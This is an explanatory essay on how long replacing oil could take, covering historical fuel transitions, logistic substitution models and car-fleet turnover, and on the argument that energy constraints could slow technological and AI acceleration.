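# How long replacing oil would take, and whether energy limits technological acceleration

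## Oil's place in the energy system and the argument that it limits technology

Oil is a liquid mixture of hydrocarbons that companies pump from underground rock, and it supplies more of the world's energy than any other fuel. The world uses a little over 100 million barrels a day (mb/d, the usual unit for production and demand; a barrel is 159 litres). Most cars, lorries, ships and aircraft run on oil, and chemical companies make most plastics from oil and gas. The wells, refineries and engines used to produce, process and burn oil are the result of a century of investment.

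Energy analysts have long asked how quickly something else could replace oil, at first because they feared that supplies would run short and later because of climate change. A smaller group of writers argues that if replacement has to be slow, then oil, or energy more generally, limits how fast technology can advance, including computing and artificial intelligence (AI).

### What the world uses oil for

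FuelsEurope's *Statistical Report 2026* (2026), a yearbook from the trade body of European refiners, puts average demand for refined products in 2025 at 103.9 million barrels per day. The data come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body whose statistics most energy analysts rely on. The figure includes biofuels and the fuel that refineries burn themselves. The Asia-Pacific region used 38% of the total, the Americas 31% and Europe 14%.

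The energy data company Enerdata breaks down oil's uses in 2023. Its shares cover final consumption, meaning oil that reaches its users, so they exclude the small amount that power stations burn.

| Use | Share of final oil consumption, 2023 | Typical products | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road transport | 47% | petrol, diesel | cars, lorries, buses |
| Other transport | 14% | jet fuel, marine fuel, diesel | aircraft, ships, trains |
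| Non-energy uses | 21% | naphtha, ethane, liquefied petroleum gas (LPG), bitumen | chemical plants, road building |
| Homes, services and farming | 11% | heating oil, LPG, diesel | boilers, cookers, tractors |
| Industry | 7% | fuel oil, diesel | furnaces, boilers, machinery |

The Star's *IEA's bullish oil outlook is a nod to Trump* (2025) gives a similar estimate of the road share, at around 45% of all oil use. An online summary of the IEA's 2025 outlook, *IEA World Energy Outlook 2025 (WEO-2025)*, puts 2024 oil use at about 7 mb/d for aircraft and 5 mb/d for ships, or roughly 7% and 5% of world demand. The mix varies by region. FuelsEurope puts the European Union's shares at 52% for road transport, 10% for aviation, and 9% each for shipping and petrochemicals.

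Demand is already growing faster for some of these uses than for others. World oil demand rose by only 0.65 mb/d in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026). In China, petrol and diesel use barely changed, as drivers bought electric cars and hauliers bought lorries that run on natural gas. Almost all of the country's growth came from chemical plants, which have no comparable substitute for oil as a raw material and used about 200,000 barrels a day more than the year before. In India, the largest increase came from LPG, mostly for cooking.

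Little oil is used to generate electricity. Some Middle Eastern countries, mainly Saudi Arabia, still burn it in power stations. Saudi Arabia plans to switch to more gas and renewables, and the IEA reports that the country's oil demand fell by 130,000 barrels a day in 2025 despite a hot summer.

### From well to engine

Oil comes up a well mixed with gas and water, and equipment at the field separates them. Pipelines and tankers then carry the crude oil to a refinery, often on another continent. The consultancy Rystad estimates that moving fossil fuels of all kinds takes about 45% of the world's shipping activity, a figure cited in *The incredible inefficiency of fossils* (2024) by RMI, an American clean-energy institute. At the refinery, operators boil the crude and separate it by temperature in a column, drawing off petrol and naphtha near the top, jet fuel and diesel lower down, and bitumen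 at the bottom. Other units crack heavy molecules into lighter ones and remove sulphur. The fuel then moves through more pipelines, depots and road tankers to filling stations, airports and harbours before an engine burns it.

Shafaq News (2026), citing IEA data, reported that world oil supply was 106.6 mb/d in January 2026, just after refineries had processed a record 86.3 mb/d of crude. Most of the gap consists of biofuels and light liquids from gas fields, many of which go to chemical plants without passing through a crude distillation column.

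A refinery makes petrol, diesel, naphtha and jet fuel together. It can shift the proportions within limits, but it cannot make jet fuel alone, so if one use of oil disappears, the others still need much of the same plant. The parts of the supply chain also depend on one another. A diesel lorry is useless without filling stations, which are useless without refineries to supply them. Energy systems usually change slowly because such equipment is expensive and lasts a long time, according to the *Energy Primer* (2015) from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria.

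### A barrel's heat and a barrel's service

Comparing oil with its alternatives requires a common unit. Statisticians measure energy in exajoules (EJ), each a billion billion joules, and electricity in terawatt-hours (TWh). One exajoule equals 278 TWh. A gigawatt (GW) is a rate of supply, and one gigawatt running all year gives 8.76 TWh. The IEA equates the 2025 rise of 0.65 million barrels a day (mb/d) with 1.2 EJ a year. At that ratio, 100 mb/d of oil carries about 185 EJ a year, or nearly 5,900 GW supplied continuously.

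It would be easy to conclude that a world without oil needs 5,900 GW of power stations running day and night. But that figure measures the heat in the oil, and most users want something else from it. Energy analysts therefore count at several points along the way:

- **Primary energy** is energy as found in nature, such as crude oil or coal.
- **Final energy** is what reaches the user, such as petrol in a tank or electricity at a socket.
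- **Useful energy** is the motion, heat or light that the user gets out of the equipment.

Our World in Data's *Primary, secondary, final, and useful energy* (2022) adds a stage after primary energy, for fuel or power as it leaves the refinery or power station. The IEA gave useful energy a central place in its annual outlook for the first time in 2026. Its estimates for 2025, which van der Leun quotes in *Useful energy demand (IEA)* (2026), are 670 EJ of primary energy, about 470 EJ of final energy and around 275 EJ of useful energy. Nearly 60% of primary energy is therefore lost before it provides a service, about half of that in users' own equipment. The IEA models useful energy, which no meter records, from data on more than 200 technologies. The measure can also hide wasteful choices. Van der Leun points out that all the electricity that moves a heavy electric car counts as useful, even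 where an electric bicycle would have made the same trip on a fraction of it.

Some of the energy that statistics count as final energy is used to run the fuel system itself. RMI found that this accounted for 7 EJ of the 418 EJ of final energy recorded in 2019, mostly as fuel for the ships and pipelines that move other fuel. This demand would disappear once that other fuel no longer needed to be moved.

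A single barrel of oil, which holds about 1,700 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of heat, gives a rough example of the distinction. A petrol engine turns perhaps a quarter of that heat, or 425 kWh, into motion. An electric motor can be 90% efficient, so it would need a little over 500 kWh from the grid to produce the same motion, including charging losses. The gap is wider in heating. The Energy Institute's *The A to Z of the Energy Transition* gives an efficiency of 80-90% for a gas boiler and 300-400% for a heat pump, which moves heat in from outdoors instead of making it. An oil boiler is about as efficient as a gas one, so a heat pump could replace the heat from a whole barrel with about 410 kWh of electricity. If a gas-fired station generates the electricity at 50% efficiency, however, supplying the electric car's 500 kWh takes about 1,000 kWh of gas, which cancels much of the saving.

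Other uses of oil do not shrink in this way. Airliners need a lot of energy for little weight, and batteries cannot yet store enough for long routes. Making synthetic jet fuel from electricity takes more energy than the fuel contains. Plastics plants use naphtha for its carbon and hydrogen, so replacing it requires another source of those atoms.

Manufacturers still have to build an electric car and a charger for each petrol car that leaves the road, even though electric cars use less energy. The amount of building therefore doesn't fall in proportion to energy use.

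### Three different end points

"The end of oil" can mean any of three events, decades apart, and much of the disagreement over timing comes from writers meaning different events.

*The peak* is the year of highest oil demand. S&P Global reported in July 2026 that the IEA has said it could come as early as 2030 under governments' stated policies. The date of the peak is a poor guide to later demand. In the stated-policies scenario of *IEA World Energy Outlook 2025 (WEO-2025)*, the world still uses 97 mb/d in 2050.

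Calling oil a "minor fuel" refers to its share of energy use. Historians of energy often use shares because they show one fuel displacing another, but oil's share can fall while the number of barrels rises. Oil's share of total energy demand peaked at 46% and fell below 30% for the first time fifty years later, in 2024, according to the IEA. Over the last thirty of those years, final consumption of oil grew by more than half, according to Enerdata. If "minor" means a tenth of primary energy, then at the 2025 total the world would still use about 36 million barrels of oil a day, a third of the present flow, and would need the wells, tankers and refineries to supply it.

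*The last use* of oil may never come, or may hardly matter when it does. Lubricants, bitumen and a few chemicals could still require some oil long after the last petrol car is scrapped.

A forecast of a peak in 2030 and a claim that replacement takes sixty years can therefore both be right.

### The argument in four premises

Technological acceleration means a rising rate of technical progress. In some accounts AI drives it, by taking over the research that improves AI, and the most extreme version is the "singularity", a point past which machines improve themselves so fast that nobody can foresee the result. The argument that energy will prevent or slow this has four premises:

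1. Oil supply will fall, or some event will cut it, in the same decades in which forecasters expect technology to accelerate.
2. Replacing oil takes decades, even with great effort.
3. The growth of computing depends on oil, or on energy and equipment that oil's replacement also needs.
4. Faster technology cannot shorten the replacement enough.

*Conclusion:* energy limits technological acceleration.

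The argument needs all four premises. If oil supply didn't fall, there would be no deadline, and a slow replacement would do no harm. If oil could be replaced quickly, the shortage would pass. If computing had no link to oil, it could keep growing through a shortage that hurt everyone else. The last premise is needed because, even if the other three are true, AI itself might design and build the new energy system in time.

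Oil supply could fall because of geology or war. Most proponents of the Claim that it will fall have had *peak oil* in mind, the point after which world production declines for good because the easy deposits have gone. War can also take oil off the market, as it did in 2026. The IEA calls the continuing crisis in the Strait of Hormuz the largest energy shock in history (Evans, *IEA: 'Largest energy shock in history' is 'turbocharging' electrification*, 2026). Oil is linked to computing directly, through the diesel that mines and cargo ships burn, and through competition, because data centres and electric vehicles need the same transformers, copper and generating capacity.

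### Who has made the argument

The physicist Richard Jones made an early version of this argument in an essay of about 2008, *Our faith in technology*, which mainly disputed the belief that technology advances under its own momentum. In Jones's view, Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years or so, was a target that an industry used to coordinate its work, and it held only while society stayed stable enough to support that industry. That society depended on fossil fuel. British energy use had risen from about 20 gigajoules (GJ) per person a year in 1800 to 175 GJ, equivalent to more than four tonnes of oil. Making ten tonnes of steel took eight and a quarter tonnes of oil, and Google was already siting its data centres near cheap power, as aluminium companies do with their smelters. Jones wrote that Moore's law would end abruptly if resource shortage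 or runaway climate change brought society down.

This claim is more conditional than its reputation as a "peak oil" argument suggests. The term came not from Jones but from the technology blogger Brian Wang, who replied under the essay that the world could manage an oil shortage, perhaps with some difficulty, by moving to biofuels, nuclear power and renewables. Jones hoped that nanotechnology would make solar power cheap enough to power an industrial society.

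Writers on peak oil also took up the theme. John Michael Greer, who wrote as "the Archdruid", argued in 2010 that for three centuries economic development had meant replacing human labour with machines, and that the end of cheap energy would upset that idea. *Robots vs Relocalists* (2010) quoted Greer at length and disagreed with him. A month later, Resilience's *Singularity > Climate Change > Peak Oil > Financial Crisis* (2010) instead ranked the singularity as a larger problem than peak oil. It argued that peak oil would arrive by about 2030, but that wind, solar and nuclear power were known alternatives that yielded plenty of net energy.

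Milder versions of the argument concern a slowdown rather than a collapse. In *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity*, LePoire observes that rising complexity has so far seemed to need a rising flow of energy, and asks whether this trend will change as limits approach. According to *Energy requirements of the singularity*, acceleration seems to need more energy unless efficiency grows even faster.

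The fullest statement of the argument is *The great energy descent (short version)* (2022), a prize-winning post on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. It contains something close to all four premises. It argues that oil production will decline before 2040 because companies have already taken the cheapest deposits. Energy transitions usually take 50 to 70 years, while opening a mine takes 7 to 15 and building a nuclear plant takes 10 to 15. Solar panels, wind turbines and batteries also depend on oil, which fuels the lorries and ships that move their parts and the mines that supply their metals. Innovation will not solve the problem, in its view, because efficiency gains have slowed and a new energy source would arrive too late. The post puts the chance of an "energy descent" in the coming decades above 85%. It adds that in some scenarios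 the descent could prevent advanced AI altogether, which it counts as a possible benefit.

The post also describes a disagreement with David Denkenberger, co-founder of ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe. Denkenberger expects that once a solution is on the market, the rewards will be large enough for companies to expand it in time. The post argues that energy prices cannot rise indefinitely, because once spending on energy passes about 10% of world output, it causes a recession, and investment in slow projects such as mines and smelters dries up just when it should grow.

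A newcomer to LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, later asked how likely it is that energy decline will seriously delay or end future AI development. The post gave two links between oil and AI. Data centres need energy to run, and building them takes oil for mining, processing and shipping the materials. The post then described three camps. The first expects a return to pre-industrial life once oil with a high energy return on investment (EROI) runs out. EROI is the energy a source delivers over its life divided by the energy spent to build and run it. The second camp sees no cause for worry, because peak-oil forecasts have failed before. The third expects society to simplify in some respects while it builds up renewables and nuclear power early.

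The first reply was that oil is mainly a transport fuel and rarely makes electricity, so the questioner should be looking at coal and natural gas. This addresses the power that data centres use. The diesel used in mines and ships is a separate matter, which the reply's writer treated as part of a wider and "complex" question of what it would take to replace oil in transport. The writer had no doubt that the world could in principle do without fossil fuels, since about 170,000 terawatts of solar energy are available and total use is under 20, but did not know whether people would handle the change skilfully enough.

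## How long past changes of fuel took

The premise that replacing oil takes decades, even with great effort, rests mostly on history. Coal, oil and natural gas each took longer than a working life to reach a large share of the world's energy use. Some researchers see something like a natural law in that record. Others have collected cases in which a whole country changed its main fuel in about ten years. The two groups debated the question in 2016, and much of their disagreement was about when a transition should be counted as starting.

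### Fuels as competing products

The physicist Cesare Marchetti went looking for the law in the 1970s, at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis. Marchetti (1977), in *Primary energy substitution models*, applied to energy some rules that had already worked for other commodities. Marchetti (1975), in *Primary Energy Substitution Models*, an earlier version of the same work, started from the hypothesis that fuels compete for a market much as brands of soap do, or rival ways of making steel. Fisher and Pry, two researchers at General Electric, had found a simple pattern in such contests. A newcomer's share grows at a percentage rate proportional to the part of the market it has not yet taken. Growth is therefore almost exponential at the start and slows as the market fills, which gives an S-shaped "logistic" curve:

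f = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − t₀)))

Here f is the new fuel's market share in year t, t₀ is the year its share reaches 50%, and k sets the speed. The equation is equivalent to ln(f/(1 − f)) = k(t − t₀), so plotting ln(f/(1 − f)) against t turns the S-curve into a straight line. Two points are then enough to determine the model's prediction of the fuel's share in every later year.

The usual measure of speed is the takeover time, the number of years a share takes to rise from 10% to 90%. The left-hand side of the straight-line version equals −ln 9 at 10% and ln 9 at 90%, so the takeover time is 2 ln 9 / k. A source with a takeover time of 30 years has a k of about 0.146, and needs about 31 years to go from 1% to 50% of the market and 46 years to go from 1% to 90%. It spends the first 16 of those years getting from 1% to 10%, while it still looks unimportant.

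Energy markets usually contain more than two competitors, so Marchetti and Nakicenovic (1979) extended the method in *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model*. In their model, every fuel except one follows its own logistic curve of growth or decline. The exception is the oldest fuel still gaining share, which receives whatever the others leave. Its share rises, levels off and then begins a logistic decline, at which point the next oldest fuel receives the remainder. A declining fuel keeps losing share at the same rate, whatever fuels arrive later.

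This fitted the past very well. Marchetti and Nakicenovic tested it on about 300 cases, ranging from the whole world to single electricity industries. In one test they used only world data from 1900 to 1920 to project each fuel's share over the next fifty years, which included the Great Depression and the Second World War. The largest error they reported was about 7 percentage points, for natural gas. They wrote that the system seemed to follow its own schedule.

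Worldwide, a new energy source took about 100 years to grow from a 1% share to 50%, which corresponds to a k of 0.046 and a takeover time of about 96 years. Half of those 100 years passed before the source reached 10%. Single countries moved faster. Oil made the same climb in about 25 years in West Germany and closer to 50 in France.

Marchetti also concluded that scarcity had not driven coal's decline or oil's rise. Coal started to lose its share of the American market around the First World War, when the country had more coal than it could foreseeably burn, and oil gained share while coal was still plentiful. Marchetti expected the world to leave oil in the same way, long before it ran out.

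### What the curves got wrong

The model's forecasts began to fail almost as soon as it was published. *Energy scenarios* (Devezas, LePoire and colleagues, 2008) compared its projections for the end of the twentieth century with what had happened.

| Fuel | Forecast share of world energy, about 2000 | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Oil | 25% | 37% |
| Natural gas | 52% | 25% |
| Coal | 10% | 25% |

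Marchetti and Nakicenovic projected that oil would virtually disappear as a primary energy source in West Germany by 2000. They recognised that cars would need another fuel and suggested liquefied natural gas, hydrogen or methanol, but cars continued to run on petrol and diesel.

From the mid-1980s the world's fuel shares hardly changed. Vaclav Smil, a historian of energy whose work dominates this subject, was among the early critics to point this out. He attributed it to changes that no curve fitted to earlier data could have predicted, among them the stalling of nuclear power, the collapse of the Soviet Union and a worldwide revival of coal. The coal revival was a particular problem for the model, which does not allow a declining fuel to recover.

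Devezas and colleagues tried to restore the pattern by treating energy efficiency as another competing fuel, reasoning that insulation or a better engine can replace fuel. They estimated its "share" from the rise in economic output per unit of energy since 1960, and merged oil and gas into a single fluid fuel. With these changes, the data fit S-curves again. But saved energy can't be measured directly, and a modeller who can merge fuels and add an estimated one has a good chance of finding some combination that fits.

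The forecaster Theodore Modis wrote that the classic model was "unquestionably no longer valid" and refitted it to data from 1965 onwards. Two versions of this work show how unstable such forecasts are. *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (Modis, 2024) used data to 2018 and forecast that wind, solar and other new renewables would supply 5.4% of world energy in 2050. *Forecasting the Mix of World Energy Needs by mid-21st Century* (Modis, 2024) used data to 2020 and raised that forecast to 28%, while lowering the combined share of coal and oil in 2050 from 56% to 30%. The earlier version forecast that the world would use 7% more oil in 2050 than in 2018, and the later one that it would use a third less than in 2022.

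New data explain only part of that difference. BP, the source of the statistics, had revised them in the meantime, and Modis had changed how the fuels were grouped. To the eye, both versions fit the past about equally well, so a good fit is little help in choosing between the forecasts. The logistic equation is still useful for describing a substitution that is well under way, but its record does not support using it to predict when oil use will end.

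### Smil's dates and the 1% rule

Smil bases his own case that transitions are slow on historical dates rather than a fitted curve. He measures a transition from the introduction of a new source until it holds a substantial share of the market. Coal passed 25% of world energy in 1871, centuries after the first commercial mines in England, and overtook wood and other biomass in the late 1880s. Penn State's *Energy Transitions*, a course page that draws on Smil's work, gives dates for oil and natural gas. Commercial oil production began in the 1860s, and oil took about 50 years to reach 10% of the market and another 30 to reach 25%. Natural gas became available around 1900 but reached 20% only in 1970. Its share in 2008 was half of what forecasters had expected in the 1970s.

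Smil rejects comparisons between energy and computer chips, and concludes that the fossil-fuel system is too large and expensive to displace in a decade or two, or even in five decades. He means coal, oil and gas together, and replacing oil alone would be a much smaller job. His conclusion also rests on a small sample of past changes of fuel. Coal, oil and gas spread because people found them cheaper or more useful than what they had. Unlike today, hardly anyone was trying to get rid of the older fuel by a certain date.

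Changing fuels takes longer if the new technology has yet to be invented. An article on Resilience reports that technologies for generating electricity took an average of 43 years to go from discovery to widespread adoption (about 20% of the potential market). The same research found long periods of stagnation followed by rapid growth, depending on regulation and social conditions.

Kramer and Haigh proposed a more exact rule in 2009. They found that a new energy source in the twentieth century grew by about 26% a year, or tenfold in a decade, until it supplied around 1% of the world's energy. Its growth then became roughly linear, and its share levelled off. They attributed this slowdown to manufacturers avoiding building more factories than they will need once the market is full, and to owners being reluctant to scrap equipment that still works.

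The rule matters because of what it implies for growth beyond 1%. A source growing at 26% a year adds about a quarter of a percentage point in the year after it reaches 1%. If it kept adding that amount each year, it would take some 90 years to reach 25%. A logistic curve with the same early growth would reach 25% in about 15 years. It is hard to tell the two patterns apart while a source is small, which is when people most want to know which is right.

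Solar power is a test of Kramer and Haigh's rule. In Modis's later forecast, it grows from 14 exajoules in 2022, already more than 2% of world energy, to 53 in 2030. That is growth of 18% a year, well past the point at which growth should turn linear under the rule.

### The fast cases

Benjamin Sovacool, an energy-policy researcher, argued in *How long will it take?* (2016) that the evidence did not always support the consensus view that energy transitions take decades or centuries. His *The history and politics of energy transitions* (2016) describes ten cases, affecting almost a billion people, in which a technology or fuel went from 1% to 25% of its market in one to sixteen years.

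Some large changes of fuel took twelve years or less. The Netherlands found a giant gas field at Groningen in 1959, when gas supplied under 2% of the country's energy, and by 1971 gas supplied half. In 1965 the government decided to close every coal mine in the province of Limburg within a decade. The closures ended some 75,000 jobs, and the government paid for new industries and retraining. Denmark made 90% of its electricity from oil in 1976 and 95% from coal five years later. Indonesia gave households free gas stoves and cut its subsidy for kerosene, and the number of gas stoves rose from 3 million to 43 million in about three years.

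The fuels involved make these cases less encouraging as precedents for replacing oil. Kuwait, the fastest national case at two years, switched to oil. Indonesia replaced kerosene with liquefied petroleum gas, much of which comes from the same refineries. Denmark replaced oil with coal in one sector.

Rowell (2016), in *Fossils Fuels Could be Phased Out "Within 10 Years"*, a post for the campaign group Oil Change International, simplified Sovacool's work into a claim that the world could drop fossil fuels in a decade. Sovacool's own, milder conclusion was that both camps were partly right, and that the speed of a transition often depended on what analysts counted and when they started counting.

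Grubler, Wilson and Nemet (2016), in *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions*, replied that Sovacool had compared unlike things. For example, the historical studies timed a fuel's rise to 50% of the market, while Sovacool stopped at 25%. Grubler and colleagues said that stopping at 25% halved the times, so they doubled Sovacool's figures to between 6 and 32 years. The doubled figures were still shorter than the 47 to 69 years for changes of fuel in western Europe in the twentieth century.

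Doubling the times is too large a correction, because on the logistic curve that Grubler and colleagues use, going from 1% to 50% takes only about 1.3 times as long as going from 1% to 25%. The corrected range would be roughly 4 to 21 years. The gap is still large, so the different endpoints explain little of it.

Their other objections are stronger. Brazil's one-year transition to cars that run on any mixture of petrol and ethanol was a change in new-car sales. These cars made up 90% of new sales by 2009, but only 40% of registered cars in 2010, when home-grown ethanol supplied 18% of the energy used on Brazil's roads. Catalytic converters in the United States followed a similar pattern. Nearly every new car had one within a year of the rules changing, but it took 20 years for 98% of the cars on the road to have one. For this reason, some models calculate the speed of change from how long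 equipment lasts.

A new technology also goes through a formative phase, the years of trial and adaptation between its first commercial use and the start of its rapid growth. Bento and Wilson, whose results Grubler and colleagues report, measured this phase for 16 energy technologies, from the first sustained sales until 2.5% of potential users had adopted the technology. It averaged 22 years. Nuclear power, jet aircraft and catalytic cracking in refineries were quicker, helped by military customers around the Second World War who cared little about price. Sovacool's cases mostly leave these years out, because countries that adopt late can buy a technology that others have already developed.

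Size and complexity matter as well. Smil's reply to Sovacool was that "scale matters", and Grubler and colleagues found that the technologies with the largest eventual markets took the longest to fill them. They also compared transport in the United States and the Soviet Union, two countries with very different economies:

| Change | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing steam locomotives on existing track | 12 years | 13 years |
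| Improving existing track | 26 years | 27 years |
| Building the railway network | 54 years | 37 years, then 44 for a later expansion |
| Building all transport infrastructure | 80 years | 80 years |

The times in the table are takeover times. An electric car somewhat resembles a new locomotive on old track because it uses existing roads and an existing grid, but the chargers and stronger cables it needs push it towards the second row. Synthetic jet fuel belongs lower down because making it requires a new industry. It is also still early in its formative phase, while electric cars are already holding back demand for petrol and diesel in China. A single figure for "replacing oil" therefore averages over uses at quite different stages.

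A fast change is still possible. Grubler and colleagues also review older studies of industrial innovations, which found takeover times from 2 years, for tin cans in American brewing, to 52 years, for a weaving technology in British textile mills. The industry, the cost of the investment and the profit expected from it explained most of the variation. Electric light replaced gas and kerosene for 80% of American lighting within 25 years because it was much better and kept getting cheaper. Grubler and colleagues doubt that a worldwide change of energy system, much of whose benefit goes to the climate rather than the buyer, can happen that fast. They expect it to take many decades.

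The evidence is also biased, because researchers write up successes more often than failures. India, for example, has tried repeatedly to move its households to cleaner cooking, but by 2016 it had seen far less change than China or Indonesia.

### French reactors from two starting dates

French nuclear power shows how much the measured length of a transition depends on the starting date. In 1974, after the first oil crisis, Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced a programme to generate all the country's electricity from reactors. By 1982, 8 years after the announcement, nuclear power supplied almost 40% of French electricity.

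But France had founded its atomic energy commission in 1945 and started its first research reactor in 1948. The same achievement took 37 years if counted from 1945. Sovacool lists both dates as defensible starting points, along with others as early as the German fission experiments of 1938.

Using market shares instead of announcements doesn't solve the problem either, because the result depends on the starting year. Nuclear power supplied 4% of French electricity in 1970 and 10% in 1978. A logistic curve through the 1970 and 1982 figures gives a takeover time of 19 years, while a curve through the 1978 and 1982 figures gives just under 10. Changing only the starting year nearly doubles the measured speed for the same reactors.

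The 8-year count, from 1974, shows how fast a determined government can spread a technology that already works. For a technology that still needs inventing, the 37-year count from 1945 is the better guide, though many hoped-for technologies never arrive. The premise about oil allows for great effort, so the shorter count is fairer wherever a working substitute exists.

France had the advantages of one state-owned utility with its own engineers, a central government that could make the decision, and a standard reactor design. Even so, it built 56 reactors between 1974 and 1989, although the plan had called for 80 by 1985. The 40% was a share of electricity, which is only part of a country's energy use.

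### Whether the old fuel goes away

A fuel's market share can fall even while the world burns more of it. The French historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz argues that the idea of an energy transition misdescribes the past, because new fuels were added to old ones and seldom replaced them. Fuels also increased demand for one another. Coal mines needed timber to hold up their tunnels, and the oil industry needed steel from mills that burned coal. *Pivoting toward Energy Transition* reports that the amount of wood the world burns each year has stayed about the same since 1800, and that coal use has grown enormously since the 1950s. Marchetti's charts show both fuels declining because they plot market shares.

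Marchetti warned in 1975 that phasing out a source did not necessarily mean producing less of it. At the historical pace (k = 0.046), oil's share of world energy would take 29 years to fall from 30% to 10%. If total energy use grew by 2% a year over that time, the long-run trend Marchetti used, it would end up 79% higher, and oil use would fall by only 40%. If the same loss of share took 55 years, oil use would not fall at all.

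We can calculate how many barrels the world will burn from a forecast of shares only if we also have a forecast of total demand. This weakens the historical evidence on both sides. Smil's dates show how slowly new fuels grew but include almost no examples of the world giving up an old one. Sovacool also concluded that most transitions had been "cumulative rather than fully substitutive".

A new energy source's share can also understate how much of the old source it has replaced. An electric car needs less than a third of the energy that a petrol car takes from oil, so if statisticians count electricity at its own energy content, its share looks small compared with the oil it has replaced.

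Fressoz's pattern is strongest for the world as a whole, and many countries have broken it. In a brief for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Tsafos (2018) looked for cases since 1965 in which a fuel lost both market share and absolute volume. Seven economies reduced both oil's market share and the amount of oil they used after the oil shocks of the 1970s.

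| Economy | Period | Oil's share of energy | Change in oil use |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1973–85 | 70% to 43% | −33% |
| Germany | 1973–84 | 49% to 36% | −23% |
| Canada | 1979–85 | 45% to 32% | −22% |
| Japan | 1978–85 | 75% to 57% | −20% |
| Italy | 1973–84 | 76% to 62% | −17% |
| Taiwan | 1978–84 | 75% to 53% | −12% |
| Spain | 1980–91 | 71% to 52% | −10% |

These are the most useful precedents in the literature for replacing oil, because they involve oil itself, in large economies under pressure. They show that a rich country can cut its oil use by roughly a fifth in about a decade. No country in the table came close to giving up oil, and several replaced some of the oil they cut with coal.

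Most of the savings also came from sectors where changing fuel was easier. Tsafos notes that the majority of past changes happened in power stations, industry and buildings, where an operator can replace a few large plants or connect big users to a new supply. Power stations now use little oil, so most countries cannot repeat the savings made there. Most of the remaining oil is used in transport, where there are fewer precedents. Biofuels took a fifth of Brazil's transport energy in under 15 years, and in Iran natural gas went from 2% to 15% in six. The last complete change in road transport was the car's replacement of the horse, which had a takeover time of 12 years.

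## How equipment lifetimes set the pace

For oil, takeover times depend largely on how long equipment lasts. People usually keep a working car until it wears out or costs too much to repair, even if a better one comes on sale, so a new kind of car can spread only as fast as old cars leave the road. Energy modellers call this process stock turnover. It explains why Brazil's flexible-fuel cars dominated new sales while they were still a minority of the cars in use.

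### From sales to fuel

In a switch to electric cars, the first thing to change is the sales share, the proportion of new cars that are electric. The number of old cars scrapped each year determines how many new ones are needed to replace them. Together, the sales share and the scrappage rate determine how quickly the fleet share, the proportion of all cars in use that are electric, changes. Fuel use falls last, by an amount that depends on how far people drive the remaining petrol cars and how much fuel those cars burn per kilometre.

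The delay is already visible in electric cars, whose share of the fleet is far below their share of sales. According to the IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026), people bought more than 20 million electric cars in 2025, a quarter of all new cars. The IEA expects the world's electric fleet to grow more than sixfold by 2035, to as many as 510 million vehicles, which implies at most 85 million in 2025. Sales of about 80 million cars a year, each lasting about 17 years, imply a total fleet of some 1.35 billion. Electric cars were therefore only about 6% of the fleet. Electric vehicles of all kinds avoided about 1.7 mb/d of oil use, less than 4% of what road transport burns. That share is low partly because the IEA counts plug-in hybrids, which still use some petrol, and partly because most lorries run on diesel.

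### Fifteen years or thirty-eight

Suppose every new car is electric from year zero, the fleet stays the same size, and owners replace 6% of it each year. The average car then lasts about 16.7 years (1/0.06). How long it takes for 90% of the fleet to become electric depends on which cars owners scrap.

If every car lasts exactly 16.7 years, owners always scrap the oldest cars. Those all run on petrol until no petrol cars are left, so the electric share rises by six percentage points a year and reaches 90% after 15 years.

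If scrappage is random with respect to age, a one-year-old car is as likely to go as a twenty-year-old one. Some of the scrapped cars are then electric, and replacing one electric car with another changes nothing. The petrol share shrinks each year by 6% of whatever remains:

petrol share = exp(−0.06t)

This takes 38 years to fall to 10%. Owners buy the same number of new cars in both cases, and the cars have the same average life.

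Survival data can show which case is closer to reality. A survival curve gives the proportion of cars still in use at each age. Held, Rosat and colleagues (2021), in *Lifespans of passenger cars in Europe*, estimated these curves for 31 countries by comparing the ages of cars in use in 2016 with past registrations. They used a Weibull function, which engineers often apply to equipment that wears out:

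S(a) = exp(−(a/λ)^β)

Here a is the car's age, λ stretches or shortens the curve, and β sets its shape. When β is 1, a car's chance of being scrapped in a given year doesn't depend on its age. As β rises, cars are scrapped at more similar ages.

In the worked example, the only petrol cars left after t years are those older than t. Their share of the fleet is the area under the survival curve beyond age t, divided by the total area under the curve. The table shows the result for the β of several countries, with the average life kept at 16.7 years so that only the shape of the curve differs.

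| Scrappage pattern | β | Years until 90% of the fleet is electric |
|---|---|---|
| Every car lasts the same time | – | 15 |
| France | 6.0 | 16 |
| Austria | 3.4 | 18 |
| Germany | 2.4 | 20 |
| Belgium | 2.0 | 22 |
| Random | 1.0 | 38 |

Held and colleagues only allowed β to lie between 2 and 6, so they could not have found random scrappage anywhere. Belgium's value is at the lower limit and France's is at the upper. But the values for Germany and Austria are inside the limits, and the curves fit the data for both countries almost perfectly, which would be very unlikely if scrappage were random.

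American data provide a separate check. S&P Global Mobility's *U.S. Vehicle Age Rises Again to 12.8 Years in 2025* (2025) reports that owners scrap 4.5% of the country's 289 million light vehicles a year, which implies an average life of about 22 years. In a fleet of steady size, the average age would be 11 years if every vehicle lasted equally long, or 22 years if vehicles were scrapped at random regardless of age. The actual average age is 12.8 years.

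Real fleets are therefore much closer to the 15-year case than to the 38-year one. But the 6% replacement rate is optimistic for the United States. At 4.5% a year, and with Austria's scrappage pattern, replacing 90% of the fleet would take about 24 years.

### Exports, driving and early scrapping

A petrol car that leaves one country's fleet may keep running in another. Held and colleagues estimate that a car stays in the national fleet for an average of 8 years in Luxembourg, 15 in Germany and 35 in Poland. Part of this difference arises because many cars spend their early years in western Europe and their later years in the east. Luxembourg could have an almost fully electric fleet within a decade of switching its new-car sales to electric, while its old petrol cars continued to run in eastern Europe. The electric share of rich countries' fleets is therefore likely to overstate how quickly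 world oil use falls.

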